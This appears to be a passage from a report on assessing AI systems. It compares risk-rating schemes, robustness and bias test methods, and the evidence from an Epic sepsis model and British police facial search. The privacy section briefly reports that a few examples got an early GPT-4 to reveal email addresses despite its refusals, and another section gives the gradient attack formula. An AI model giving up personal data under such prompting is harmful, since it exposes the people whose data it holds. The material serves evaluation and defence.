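4. The provider documents measures that reduce the risk or show that it is under control. The catalogue groups them under data, the AI component, the software around it, and operation. A provider might add missing groups to the training data, withhold names from the model and check shortlisting rates every month.

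The assessor then works back up from the measures, judging whether they satisfy the criteria in each risk area, summarising the remaining risks for each dimension, and finally weighing the dimensions against one another. An unmet criterion may be acceptable if the gap is within reasonable limits and results from an unavoidable conflict with another dimension. For example, checking the ranking tool for discrimination against disabled applicants requires data on disability, and collecting that data creates a new privacy risk.

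Poretschkin and colleagues set no general thresholds because a value that suits one application may be too low or too restrictive for another. This makes the catalogue usable for almost any application of machine learning, but readers can learn little from a positive verdict unless they know which thresholds the assessor chose. For example, two competing ranking tools could both pass with different gaps between their results for women and men.

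### The MISSION KI standard

A newer German standard attaches a pass mark to the protection requirement. MISSION KI, a federal initiative, published this voluntary quality standard in November 2025. *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), a press release from VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, names the developers as VDE itself, PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and Fraunhofer IAIS. The standard is aimed particularly at start-ups and smaller companies and covers only systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, so it does not apply to the ranking tool.

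An assessment begins with a description of the use case. According to *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of assessment tools, this description covers the system's purpose, components, interfaces and operational context. There is some evidence that this step helps. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied 78 employees of a large industrial company who used a web tool to classify AI systems under the AI Act. In the observed sessions, people answered more confidently when the system had a clearly defined purpose and context. Those whose systems had many functions, or were still in development, often struggled.

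The next step, the protection needs analysis, typically rates needs as high, moderate or low across six values: reliability, AI-specific cybersecurity, data quality and protection, non-discrimination, transparency, and human oversight. Most of these values match a dimension of the Fraunhofer catalogue, which was one of the standard's three main sources.

The standard then breaks each value into criteria, each criterion into indicators, and each indicator into observables, which are specific enough to grade. Transparency, for example, has three criteria: traceability and documentation, explainability, and external communication. An indicator for explainability might be whether operators can understand individual decisions, and an observable might be whether the provider has tested the explanations with operators. Grades for each observable range from A, for the strongest fulfilment, to D,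 for a requirement the system does not meet.

To pass, the system must reach the minimum grade that its protection needs imply, which is an A for a high need. The OECD entry describes this comparison for each criterion in one place and for each value in another. The difference could change whether a system passes, because excellent documentation might offset poor explainability in an overall grade for transparency.

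One of the standard's examples is a system that optimises the distribution of electric power. Non-discrimination matters less here because the system's decisions depend on technical parameters. Transparency matters most because operators and regulators must be able to check why the system distributed power as it did. Reliability still matters because the standard treats it as fundamental to the quality of any AI system.

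The example is convincing as long as the software only balances loads. If it also chose which districts to disconnect during a shortage, its technical parameters could lead to unequal treatment, even with no data about residents. For instance, software that kept power on in districts with modern equipment might repeatedly cut off poorer ones. The choice of standard could also change, because the AI Act treats safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk. The use-case description therefore has to be detailed enough to show whether the software only balances loads or also decides which districts to disconnect.

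A pass means the documented measures appear appropriate to the needs, but it does not quantify the remaining risk. The result applies only to the assessed version and lapses if the intended purpose changes, external conditions shift materially or the provider modifies the system significantly.

### Schemes that give one overall class

The Fraunhofer catalogue and the MISSION KI standard rate each property separately, while other schemes give the whole application a single class.

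The AI Methods, Capabilities and Criticality Grid dates from 2021 and appears in Germany's standardisation roadmap for AI. Meyer-Vitali (2025), in *AI Act / KI-VO und Standardisierung*, still lists it among the important sources for assessing AI. It describes an application along three axes. The first is the method, such as machine learning or logical reasoning. The second is the capability, which can be sensing, processing and understanding, acting or communicating. The third is criticality, on a scale of five levels that the grid takes from the German Data Ethics Commission:

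- Level 1 covers applications with little or no potential for harm, such as purchase recommendations. They need checks for correctness but no special regulation.
- Level 2 covers some potential for harm, as with dynamic pricing that is not personalised. It brings transparency duties and audits for misconduct.
- Level 3 covers regular or significant potential for harm, as with automated lending. It adds approval procedures and outside controls.
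- Level 4 covers serious potential for harm, as with medical diagnosis or autonomous driving. It adds further duties, such as publishing algorithms and parameters.
- Level 5 covers unacceptable potential for harm, as with autonomous weapons. It calls for a partial or complete ban.

Traffic sign recognition shows why the axes are separate. The method and the capability are the same whether the software advises the driver of a garbage truck or controls a self-driving car. But the self-driving car belongs at level 4, while the advisory system can be much lower.

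An assessor can also place the parts of a system on the grid separately. For an insurer that automatically settles claims for dented fenders, the grid puts damage recognition and text analysis at level 2, and the evaluation of the case and the payment at level 3. This helps the assessor decide which component deserves the most attention. The method axis also helps with planning, because an assessor can inspect a written rule directly but has to test a neural network through its behaviour. But an assessor can't tell from the criticality level what to examine. Automated lending and fully automated logistics are both at level 3, although fairness is central to the first and may hardly matter in the second. The classification that Holoyad put to the European standards bodies in *Proposal for a Common Classification of AI Systems* used only the methods and capabilities axes, which alone can't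 distinguish the garbage truck from the self-driving car.

VDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Quality Management* (2026), a non-binding volume from the German car industry's association, covers AI used in quality management, such as cameras that inspect parts, but not AI functions in the vehicles themselves. A company using it rates a project from AIQM-1 (low risk) to AIQM-3 (high risk) in seven groups: AI regulation, data protection law, bias and fairness, transparency, financial risk, reputational risk, and product characteristics such as functional safety. The highest of the seven ratings sets the class for the whole project.

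The class determines which of 37 questions the company has to answer, from defining the application area to monitoring the system in use. Every project needs a realistic goal, for example, but only AIQM-2 and AIQM-3 projects must define explainability requirements. If a question does not apply, the company has to document why.

Using the highest rating to set the class prevents a serious risk from being averaged away. A camera that checks safety-critical welds does not get a low class just because it uses no personal data and has a small budget. But the class doesn't show which risk led to it, so a project rated AIQM-3 because a scandal could hurt the brand gets the same list of questions as one rated AIQM-3 because a bad weld could kill someone.

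The seven groups also mix different kinds of facts. Financial and reputational risk concern the harm a fault could do to the company. The transparency rating depends on how opaque the system is, so using a neural network can put a fairly harmless project in AIQM-3. In the bias group, a project in which bias may occur gets AIQM-2 if the company has processes for detecting and correcting it. Those processes help put the project in a class with fewer required checks, even though they may not work. Poretschkin and colleagues avoid this problem by rating the potential damage before considering measures against it. They also base the fairness rating on the people affected and give the company's own losses only a marginal role.

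### Objections to rating the application first

All these schemes depend on judgements of what could go wrong, and people judge this differently. The criticality grid, for example, lists automatic claims settlement as a typical level 2 application, but its own case study puts the decisive steps at level 3. Studies of related tasks also found disagreement. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters independently classified 87 requirements of the AI Act. Cohen's kappa for pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83, and agreement was lowest where the raters needed the most domain judgement. *LITMUS* (2026), which generates descriptions of the risks of AI use cases, links low agreement about future harms to subjectivity and to the raters' standpoints.

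Many people also find the classification hard. Of the 67 people who used Schnitzer and colleagues' tool without an observer, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. In the earlier, observed phase, only half of those who answered felt confident using it on their own. The researchers measured confidence and difficulty, not how often people chose the wrong class.

Better guidance can narrow the disagreement. The users in that study opened definitions and examples more often than any other kind of help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a multi-round survey of 272 experts, found the most disagreement about severity at the extremes and proposed a further study to agree on "harm anchors" for the scale. The fairness table in the Fraunhofer catalogue already offers similar anchors, since an assessor can ask whether a new system is more like a visa decision or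 a photo tag. Two people can also rate the application separately and adopt the higher rating where they differ.

Some disagreements about ratings matter more than others. In the Fraunhofer catalogue, medium and high ratings both lead to a full examination of the risk areas. Only a low rating removes a dimension, so assessors should spend most of their effort deciding between low and medium. Under MISSION KI, the choice between moderate and high also matters, because only a high need requires an A.

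Providers may also rate their own systems too low, because a lower rating means less work and sometimes an easier pass mark. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act leaves providers and deployers to assess risk when they classify their systems. MISSION KI is also designed for self-assessment, with optional external validation. Even an honest provider can influence the rating through its choice of words. According to *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a dataset for testing software that answers questions about the Act, the line between limited and minimal risk is so unclear that the keywords in a description can often determine the label.

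An outsider can check a rating more easily than a test result. A customer can challenge a low fairness rating without access to the model, knowing only what data the system uses and which decisions it feeds into. This works only if the provider publishes the ratings with the reasons for them. In *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026), VDE offers to prepare the protection needs analysis together with the provider. This adds expertise, but it also makes VDE a consultant to the company whose system it is rating. An independent assessor should do its own analysis before reading the provider's.

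The most serious weakness is that a mistaken low rating can go unnoticed. If an assessor dismisses fairness, nobody measures it, so no result can show that the rating was wrong. The Fraunhofer catalogue gives personalised advertising as an example of a low fairness requirement, which may be reasonable for shoe advertisements. But a system that shows engineering vacancies mainly to men affects who applies, so it does not meet the catalogue's own definition of low.

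The rating is meant to direct limited time to the properties that matter, so measuring everything would defeat its purpose. A quicker safeguard is to run a small test of each dismissed property, such as comparing how often women and men see the same vacancy. VDA recommends that companies with a low-class project also consider the requirements for higher classes. Assessors should also state what would reopen a rating, such as a complaint or a new use. The car-body camera rightly has a low fairness requirement while it only sorts car bodies. If the factory starts using the camera's defect counts to calculate bonuses, and the camera wrongly rejects more parts under the night shift's lighting, assessors need to measure fairness even though the task and the software are the same.

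## Matching properties to test methods

Once an assessor has decided that a property matters, they need to choose how to test it. The property's name is rarely enough to determine the method. Two assessors could both test a camera for "robustness" using entirely different experiments, and the camera could pass one and fail the other.

### Noise, changed conditions and attacks

Robustness means, roughly, that performance stays stable when the inputs change. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that an assessor has to specify which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. For software that detects shoplifters, for example, recall may have to stay stable even if false alarms become more common.

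The changes can be random noise, such as the grain and blur from an ageing sensor. To test for this, an assessor takes images with known labels, adds noise at several strengths and compares the results before and after. This takes little work because the old labels remain valid: an image of a crack still shows a crack after it is blurred. The main difficulty is making the artificial noise resemble real noise.

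When a system moves to a new hospital, country or season, many features of the inputs change together. Altered copies of old images can't fully reproduce those changes, so the assessor needs labelled data from the new conditions. Tamponi and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then compared its AUROC on other images from that hospital with its AUROC on an American dataset. The Chinese images showed confirmed tuberculosis, while the American ones showed features associated with it. A drop in AUROC could therefore come from differences in the patients, the equipment or the labels.

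In a deliberate attack, someone looks for the change that does the most damage. A tester who can see inside the model can calculate how to alter each pixel. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here x is the image, L is the model's error on it, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. Tamponi and colleagues also describe a study of kidney cancer detection that used six attack methods at three strengths each. The study reported AUROC and the attack success rate, which is how often the attacks cause misclassification.

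Testing a model with random noise can't replace testing it with deliberate attacks. Suppose a simple model adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and each pixel value can move up or down by 0.01. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.01. An attacker who chooses the direction of every change can shift it by 1, which is 100 times as much. If an image's total is 0.5 from the cut-off between two answers, the attacker can change the model's answer, but random noise almost never will.

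A failed attack is also limited evidence, since a stronger one might succeed. Formal methods can prove that no change within a stated limit alters the output, but Tamponi and colleagues note that these proofs rely on restrictive assumptions.

A system that resists attacks may still perform poorly under changed conditions, so an assessor who needs to establish both properties has to test for both. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) cites earlier research that found a trade-off between the two, but also identifies cases where adversarial perturbations improve performance under changed conditions.

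The categories partly overlap. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) puts poor image quality under changed conditions, but blur from a damaged sensor under noise. It is safer to list the actual changes, such as "fog" or "a scratched lens", and then decide which matter. Tamponi and colleagues consider attacks crucial for self-driving cars but not necessarily relevant to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. Official rules also set priorities. *Statement 28* of an Australian government AI standard requires agencies to run fault injection and stress tests but only recommends adversarial testing, so an agency could meet the mandatory criteria without using a red team.

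Privacy divides in a similar way. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) distinguishes three ways a language model can leak personal data: revealing data that someone entered while using it, reproducing data from its training, and mixing up different customers' data. For the first, it uses published results for an early version of GPT-4, which revealed email addresses in 0% of trials without an example of such a disclosure, 51% after one example and 84% after three. Reporting only the 45% average would hide how easily a few examples overcame the model's refusals.

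They test for memorised training data with different prompts and a stricter scale. An extraction rate of 30% is enough for the worst rating, compared with 60% for data entered during use, because people don't know that the model holds their data. They had no test for leaks between customers, so they left that slot empty in their entry for the risk.

### Describing methods so that an assessor can filter them

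The number of available methods makes the choice harder. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues identified 95 technical methods for a certification scheme they developed with the Swiss company CertX. The scheme did not yet cover fairness or data privacy. They found that regulations and technical standards give no clear instructions on which methods to use.

*Navigating the Landscape of AI Test Methods Using Taxonomy-Based Selection* (Pintz, Schmitz et al., 2025) proposes a taxonomy to narrow the choice. The assessor first identifies the quality criteria for a system, then selects methods that suit those criteria, the system and its application context. The taxonomy gives assessors a common way to describe methods, so they can check a method's description against the case. For example, an entry for the gradient attack could state that it needs labelled inputs and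 access to the model's gradients. An assessor who can only submit inputs and read scores could then rule out the attack without trying it.

Providers and assessors can also disagree about which method to use. Pintz and colleagues warn of potential conflicts of interest in independent assessments. A provider might favour a test that its system has already passed, or object to one that would reveal how the model works. An assessor might prefer a quick test if paid a fixed fee, or a long one if paid by the day. If both sides agree on selection rules before testing, it is harder for either to steer the result.

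Pintz and colleagues tested the taxonomy only modestly, evaluating it on part of the OECD's catalogue of metrics and applying it to two use cases. Tamponi and colleagues describe the catalogue as out of date and not designed for differences in context, and a filter can't select a method the catalogue lacks. Two use cases are also too few to show whether different assessors would choose the same methods for the same system.

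Pintz and colleagues end by describing the gaps that still keep independent assessments from being scalable and comparable. Slides from a workshop where Pintz spoke, DKE's *SMART Standards für skalierbare KI-Prüfung* (2024), list several practical obstacles to automated testing: standards have to state unambiguous, measurable requirements, someone has to provide the testing tools, and assessors have to combine automated tests with the ones they can't automate.

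### Bias tests for closed systems

Bias testing shows what such descriptions can contain. Often an assessor can see a system's inputs and outputs but not the model itself. The main methods for this situation differ in what they require, how much work they take and whether the provider's staff can run them for the assessor:

| Method | What the assessor needs | Effort | Can the provider's staff run it? |
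|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing error rates between groups | Ground truth and each person's group | Medium | Yes |
| Comparing selection rates between groups | Each person's group | Medium | Yes |
| Causal counterfactuals | A model of how personal characteristics affect one another, fitted to data | High | Yes, in two rounds |
| Differential testing | A second system that does the same job | Low if one exists, otherwise high | Yes |
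| Metamorphic testing | A rule for how outputs should respond to a change | Medium | Yes |
| Adversarial search | Many queries, each chosen after seeing earlier answers | High | No |

The effort ratings leave out the work of collecting test data, which can be considerable.

Causal counterfactuals address a weakness of simple paired tests. If an assessor changes only the name on a man's CV to a woman's, the new CV may still mention military service that was compulsory only for men. A causal counterfactual also changes the details that depend on gender. To construct one, experts have to decide which characteristics influence which others, and they may disagree.

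The last column matters for protecting business secrets. If the provider's staff run a prepared batch of inputs, the provider does not have to build a secure interface for outsiders and avoids the risk that someone uses thousands of free queries to train a copy of the model. But the assessor can't easily tell whether the staff ran every input or returned the real outputs. One safeguard is to enter some of the same inputs through the ordinary user screen and compare the outputs.

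An assessor without the provider's help can collect results from real users, ask volunteers to enter set queries, or write software that enters them. With results from real users, the assessor can only compare rates and examine individual cases, because the assessor did not choose the inputs.

### A bias test for the ranking tool

Suppose an employer asks an outside assessor whether the ranking tool disadvantages women. The provider keeps the model closed and insists that its own staff run all test inputs in batches. The employer has a year of shortlists and the forms on which applicants stated their gender.

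The assessor can't compare error rates because there is no ground truth for the rejected applicants. Adversarial search is impossible because it requires choosing each query based on earlier answers. A causal model would take months and depend on disputed assumptions about how gender affects careers. The provider could run an older version of the tool for comparison, but both versions were trained on the same hiring records and may share a bias. The remaining options are selection rates and metamorphic tests.

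For the metamorphic test, the assessor prepares 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the first name is a woman's or a man's. The test needs two thresholds, so the assessor allows the scores in a pair to differ by up to one point out of 100 and allows up to 2% of pairs to exceed that limit. In the test, 60 pairs (6%) exceed it, and the CV with the woman's name gets the lower score in 51 of them. The tool fails, and the pattern points to a disadvantage for women. If the 60 pairs had split evenly, the tool would still have failed, but for scoring erratically rather than for generally favouring men.

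The assessor also compares women's and men's selection rates in the employer's shortlists, to catch disadvantages that the paired CVs miss. But the assessor cannot tell from the rates alone what caused a gap, because the women and men who applied may have had different experience.

An assessor can use the two methods together. Suppose the provider removes first names from the model's input and the paired test no longer finds differences, but the tool still shortlists fewer women. The assessor could then add a two-year childcare break to each CV while keeping the total work experience the same. If the scores fall, the assessor has found a likely cause that neither earlier test could isolate.

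The assessor also has to choose which CVs to use. Three occupations, three levels of experience and three CV languages make 27 combinations, with about 37 pairs for each. Pairwise testing needs only nine combinations to include every occupation with every language, every occupation with every level of experience, and every level of experience with every language. Each combination then gets about 111 pairs. But the test could miss a bias that affects only senior nurses with Polish CVs if that combination is not among the nine.

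Tests like these can prove bias but can't rule it out, because nobody can try every possible CV. After a clean result, the assessor can report that 1,000 pairs showed no effect of first names above the chosen limits, but not that the tool is fair.

### Catalogues and general standards

An assessor can start from the *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which suggests methods and tools for both technical and document-based tests. The consultancies d-fine and iason (2025) summarise its contents under the same title. The catalogue has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, from fairness to monitoring, and an opening questionnaire adapts the assessment to the system and its risks. Each criterion comes with evaluation requirements, suitable test methods, possible tools and references to laws and standards.

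This saves a bank much of the work of searching for methods, but important choices remain. The area for security and robustness includes attacks, stolen models and unusual inputs, which need different tests. In usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), the security consultant Nicole Trebel criticises the lack of specific methods, thresholds or testing processes. That seems to conflict with d-fine's account, but both can be right if the methods are suggestions. Two banks could then meet the same criterion with different tests. Trebel also points out that meeting the criteria does not automatically mean complying with the AI Act. (Her company sells audits and security tests, so it benefits if banks conclude that they need outside help.)

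ISO/IEC's general standard, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, 2025), explains how to apply the established ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards to AI. The assessor identifies risks in the system and in its development and maintenance, then selects suitable test practices, approaches and techniques based on those risks rather than a fixed list of criteria. According to SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), the standard also covers test levels, processes and documentation for AI.

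The ranking tool's parser may drop part of a CV, which calls for ordinary software tests with different layouts. Its model may also penalise career breaks, which calls for a metamorphic test. The BSI catalogue gives a bank more specific help, while the ISO/IEC document applies in any sector but leaves more decisions to the assessor.

The same method can also test several properties. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, a report from the European standards body ETSI, covers differential and metamorphic tests as ways to recognise security failures. An assessor who looks under only one property, such as security or fairness, may overlook a useful method listed under another.

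### Checking the testing tools

A suitable method can still give a misleading result if the software that runs it is flawed. Suppose a model sorts products into ten classes. Its precision is 0.9 for nine of them, but it never predicts the tenth, so precision is undefined for that class. One tool counts the undefined value as zero and reports an average of 0.81. Another leaves that class out of the average and reports 0.90. If the pass threshold is 0.85, the model fails with the first tool and passes with the second.

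Kaharova, Komenda and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for AI testing tools in *Künstliche Intelligenz*. The requirements document, DIN SPEC 92006, appeared in February 2026 and responds to a need that Germany's AI standardisation roadmap identified in December 2022. Such requirements are useful because, as Forster and colleagues observe, developers built many common toolboxes largely without reference to regulation or certification, so it is unclear how suitable these toolboxes are for judging compliance.

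An assessor can also check a tool directly by running it on a small dataset and comparing the result with one worked out by hand. A bias test should detect a bias that the assessor has planted in a simple model. The assessor should record the tool's version and settings, since either can change the result.

### Fixed methods or a free choice

If assessors had to use the same test for every ranking tool, an employer could compare the results, and no provider could pick the test that suited it best. Testing would also be cheaper, because assessors could reuse the same data and software. DKE expects standardised testing tools to improve the quality and comparability of assessments.

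But a fixed test may measure the wrong thing. The tuberculosis and kidney cancer systems are both neural networks that look for disease in images, yet the researchers tested the tuberculosis system under changed conditions and the kidney cancer system against attacks. If a standard had required the same attack test for both, the results would have been comparable, but a clinic would have learned little about whether the tuberculosis classifier worked on its own patients. Tamponi and colleagues also warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, and providers can tune their systems to a test that they know in advance.

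Tamponi and colleagues worry that general standards leave too much room for arbitrary choices, so they propose three layers of guidance. General standards would define shared principles and terms, standards for each domain would identify the relevant risks, and a regularly updated repository would list suitable methods and benchmarks. They point out that the European Commission's request for standards already asks for at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from.

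Galdon Clavell and colleagues instead fix the metrics, severity scales and grading rules for a whole class of systems, and leave the scope and data to each audit. Their company, Eticas, publishes only worked examples of its tests and thresholds. Its own audits may be comparable with one another, but outsiders can't apply the full method to a system that another firm has assessed.

The best compromise is probably a small set of compulsory tests for each application area, with freedom to add others. For instance, assessors could run the same paired-name test on every ranking tool, and add tests on nursing licences and career breaks for a tool used by hospitals. They could omit a compulsory test only if they published the reason. The compulsory set should be larger where the provider selects and pays the assessor, because letting the assessor choose the methods then gives the provider more influence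 over the verdict.

### A selection procedure

The following steps work with or without a catalogue. Suppose a factory uses a camera to find cracked welds and plans to add a night shift under dimmer lamps.

1. **State the claim.** "The camera is robust" is too vague. "The camera finds at least 95% of cracked welds under the night shift's lighting" specifies the system, the metric, the threshold and the conditions.

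2. **List the methods that bear on it.** The assessor could darken existing images, photograph welds under the new lamps, use a public benchmark for changed conditions, or try to prove that small changes in brightness never alter the answer. An attack does not bear on this claim, because it is about lighting and not about someone trying to hide a crack.

3. **Strike out the methods whose conditions fail.** These conditions include ground truth, access, time and the type of data. The proof needs the model's parameters, which the provider will not share, and the benchmark contains no welds. If no method survives, the assessor should narrow the claim or report it as untested, since a weaker test under the same name would mislead readers.

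4. **Check what the remaining methods leave uncovered.** Darkened images do not reproduce the glare of the new lamps. New photographs do, but if one weld in 500 is cracked, 2,000 photographs will contain only about four cracks. The assessor can solve this by sending parts with known cracks past the camera at night. A new type of steel or a dirty lens would remain untested, and the report should list both as gaps.

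5. **Record the reasons.** The assessor should do this before running the tests, and include the rejected methods and any objections from the provider. If the factory refuses a night-time test because it would stop the production line, readers need to know that cost ruled it out. A later assessor can then run the test during a scheduled shutdown.

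## Procedural evidence and measured evidence

An assessor can examine the same property by testing the system or by reviewing the procedures around it. To find out whether the weld camera will catch cracks on the night shift, the assessor could send cracked parts past it under the new lamps. Or the assessor could read the factory's procedure for checking the camera whenever the lighting changes, and ask the shift manager which staff carry it out.

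The procedure and the interview are procedural evidence, meaning evidence of how people built and manage a system. It comes from documents, records, interviews and audits of the provider's processes. For the ranking tool, it might include the reasons for choosing the training data, the minutes of the meeting that approved the latest release and the instructions for recruiters. Measured evidence consists of results that the assessor obtains or reproduces by running the system or analysing its data, such as the results from the 1,000 pairs of CVs and the selection rates that the assessor computed from a year of shortlists.

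A reported measurement, which is a test result that the provider produced and the assessor only reads, falls between procedural and measured evidence. Suppose the provider's test report puts the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates at 0.91. Someone ran the system to get that number, but the assessor has only the report. To rely on it, the assessor has to believe that the provider ran the test as described and that the test measures the right thing. Reading the report can help show whether it measures the right thing, for example if the report lists the occupations in the test data. To check that the provider ran the test as described, the assessor has to repeat at least part of it. If the assessor also gets 0.91, the ratio becomes measured evidence.

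The same file can supply either kind of evidence. A log of recruiters' decisions is procedural evidence if the assessor only confirms that the provider keeps it. If the assessor uses the log to count how often recruiters override the top five, the count is measured evidence.

### The argument for procedural evidence

The argument begins with the premise that good processes tend to produce good systems. In *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*, Poretschkin calls this the assumption behind process testing, which he contrasts with testing the product itself. The premise is plausible, since a provider that records where its training data came from is more likely to notice that the data include few women engineers. But the evidence for it is thin. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) rely on the same premise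 and treat it as widely accepted, but acknowledge that a rigorous test would need long-term studies across several fields.

Processes also outlast a single version. If the provider updates the ranking tool every month, the results of testing the March version may no longer hold in April. An audit of how the provider tests its updates applies to both versions, and to later ones for as long as staff keep following the process.

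Finally, some duties exist only as processes. A model's outputs cannot show whether the provider would warn its customers about a serious fault, or who has the authority to switch the tool off. Poretschkin adds that many AI applications cannot operate without accompanying processes. Procedural evidence bears directly on these duties, whereas for accuracy or fairness it supports only an inference about the system.

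The main objection to that inference is that "good processes tend to give good systems" is a claim about many systems, while an assessor has to judge one. Suppose that 10% of ranking tools from well-run providers are biased, compared with 30% of the rest. A tool whose provider passes a process audit is then much less likely to be biased, but ten of every 100 such tools still are, and their paperwork looks the same as that of the other 90.

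Paperwork can also differ from practice. Kim and colleagues worry that organisations may use assurance for performative compliance, following procedures only to look responsible. An incident procedure may name a contact who left the company a year ago. An assessor can find this out by reporting an invented fault and timing the response. Even where a duty exists only as a process, the process is worth trying out.

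### The argument for measurement

Only running a system shows what it does. Nobody can work out from the project plan how the ranking tool will score a particular CV. The provider's records also cover only what its staff thought to write down. If nobody considered career breaks, they won't be in the records, but the tool may still give lower scores to applicants who took one. A test with paired CVs would show the effect regardless of which decision caused it.

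The main objection to measured evidence is that a measurement covers one version of a system, on certain inputs, under certain conditions. Poretschkin points out that a test result may become invalid if the system keeps learning in use, or if its surroundings change so that new inputs no longer resemble the training data. He concludes that AI systems need continuous testing. A measurement also doesn't show what the provider will do about a fault, and often doesn't show what caused it.

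This objection is stronger against good results than against bad ones. If the paired-CV test shows that the tool marks women down, records of careful development cannot overturn that finding.

### A sepsis model in American hospitals

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model that predicts sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and can trigger an alert.

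Epic's information sheet gave hospitals a reported AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, this range was a 95% confidence interval from three sites, and Epic gave no single best estimate.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, where random scores would give 0.5. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. When set to alert at scores of 6 or higher, the model found 843 of these cases and missed 1,709 (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only about 12% of which involved sepsis.

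In the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explained the gap between the claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. In Singh's view, Epic had built a model that predicted sepsis when clinicians recognised it, although clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. He did not accuse Epic of an error in its analysis.

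The reported measurement could thus be correct and still mislead a hospital, because it measured something other than what the hospital needed to know. A process audit might not have helped much, since an auditor could have confirmed that Epic had validated the model at three sites and marked the requirement as met. A careful reader who knew Epic's definition of sepsis could have suspected a problem, but could not have worked out the 0.63 figure from the documents.

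These results no longer apply to hospitals that have replaced the model. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different type of model that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. Counting each encounter once, they measured an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from three sites. The first version ran silently on the same patients and scored lower at every site. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version and 95 used the second.

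The new study also shows how far a measurement depends on the place and the method:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, counting each encounter once | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, counting every prediction during the stay | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score at which the model finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

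If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, its system would have found fewer than 60% of the cases. The two AUROC rows differ because a model can rate a patient correctly at some point during the stay and still give many misleading scores at other times. Other researchers found similar variation in the first version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists external results for it that range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. So although another hospital isn't trying to sell the model, its results, like the provider's, may not hold elsewhere.

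Wong, Currey and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients. They also recommend planning who responds to alerts and how staff sort out the false ones, which procedural evidence would cover. Staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts predicting sepsis within the next four hours to catch one case. The study did not examine whether the model saves lives.

### Facial search in British policing

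British police can compare a picture of an unknown person, for example from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office says that a trained operator checks every possible match, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and police treat the result as intelligence that needs corroboration. An assessor could verify these safeguards through training records and interviews without learning how often the software proposes the wrong person, or whom it proposes.

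The Home Office commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, and published the results on 4 December 2025. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, the software that the police were using. NPL used pictures from 2022 that London's Metropolitan Police had obtained for an earlier test, showing 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for these people among about 180,000 photographs, nearly all police custody images. These included roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men.

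In 3,513 searches, the person's own photograph was in the database. It came first in 3,510 of them when the software simply listed the best matches. In another 3,914 searches, the person was absent, so any match would be wrong. To limit wrong matches, an operator can set a threshold, a similarity score that a photograph must exceed before the software returns it. The hit rate below is the share of searches for people in the database that returned the right photograph. The other columns give the share of searches for absent people that returned somebody else:

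| Threshold | Hit rate, everyone | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
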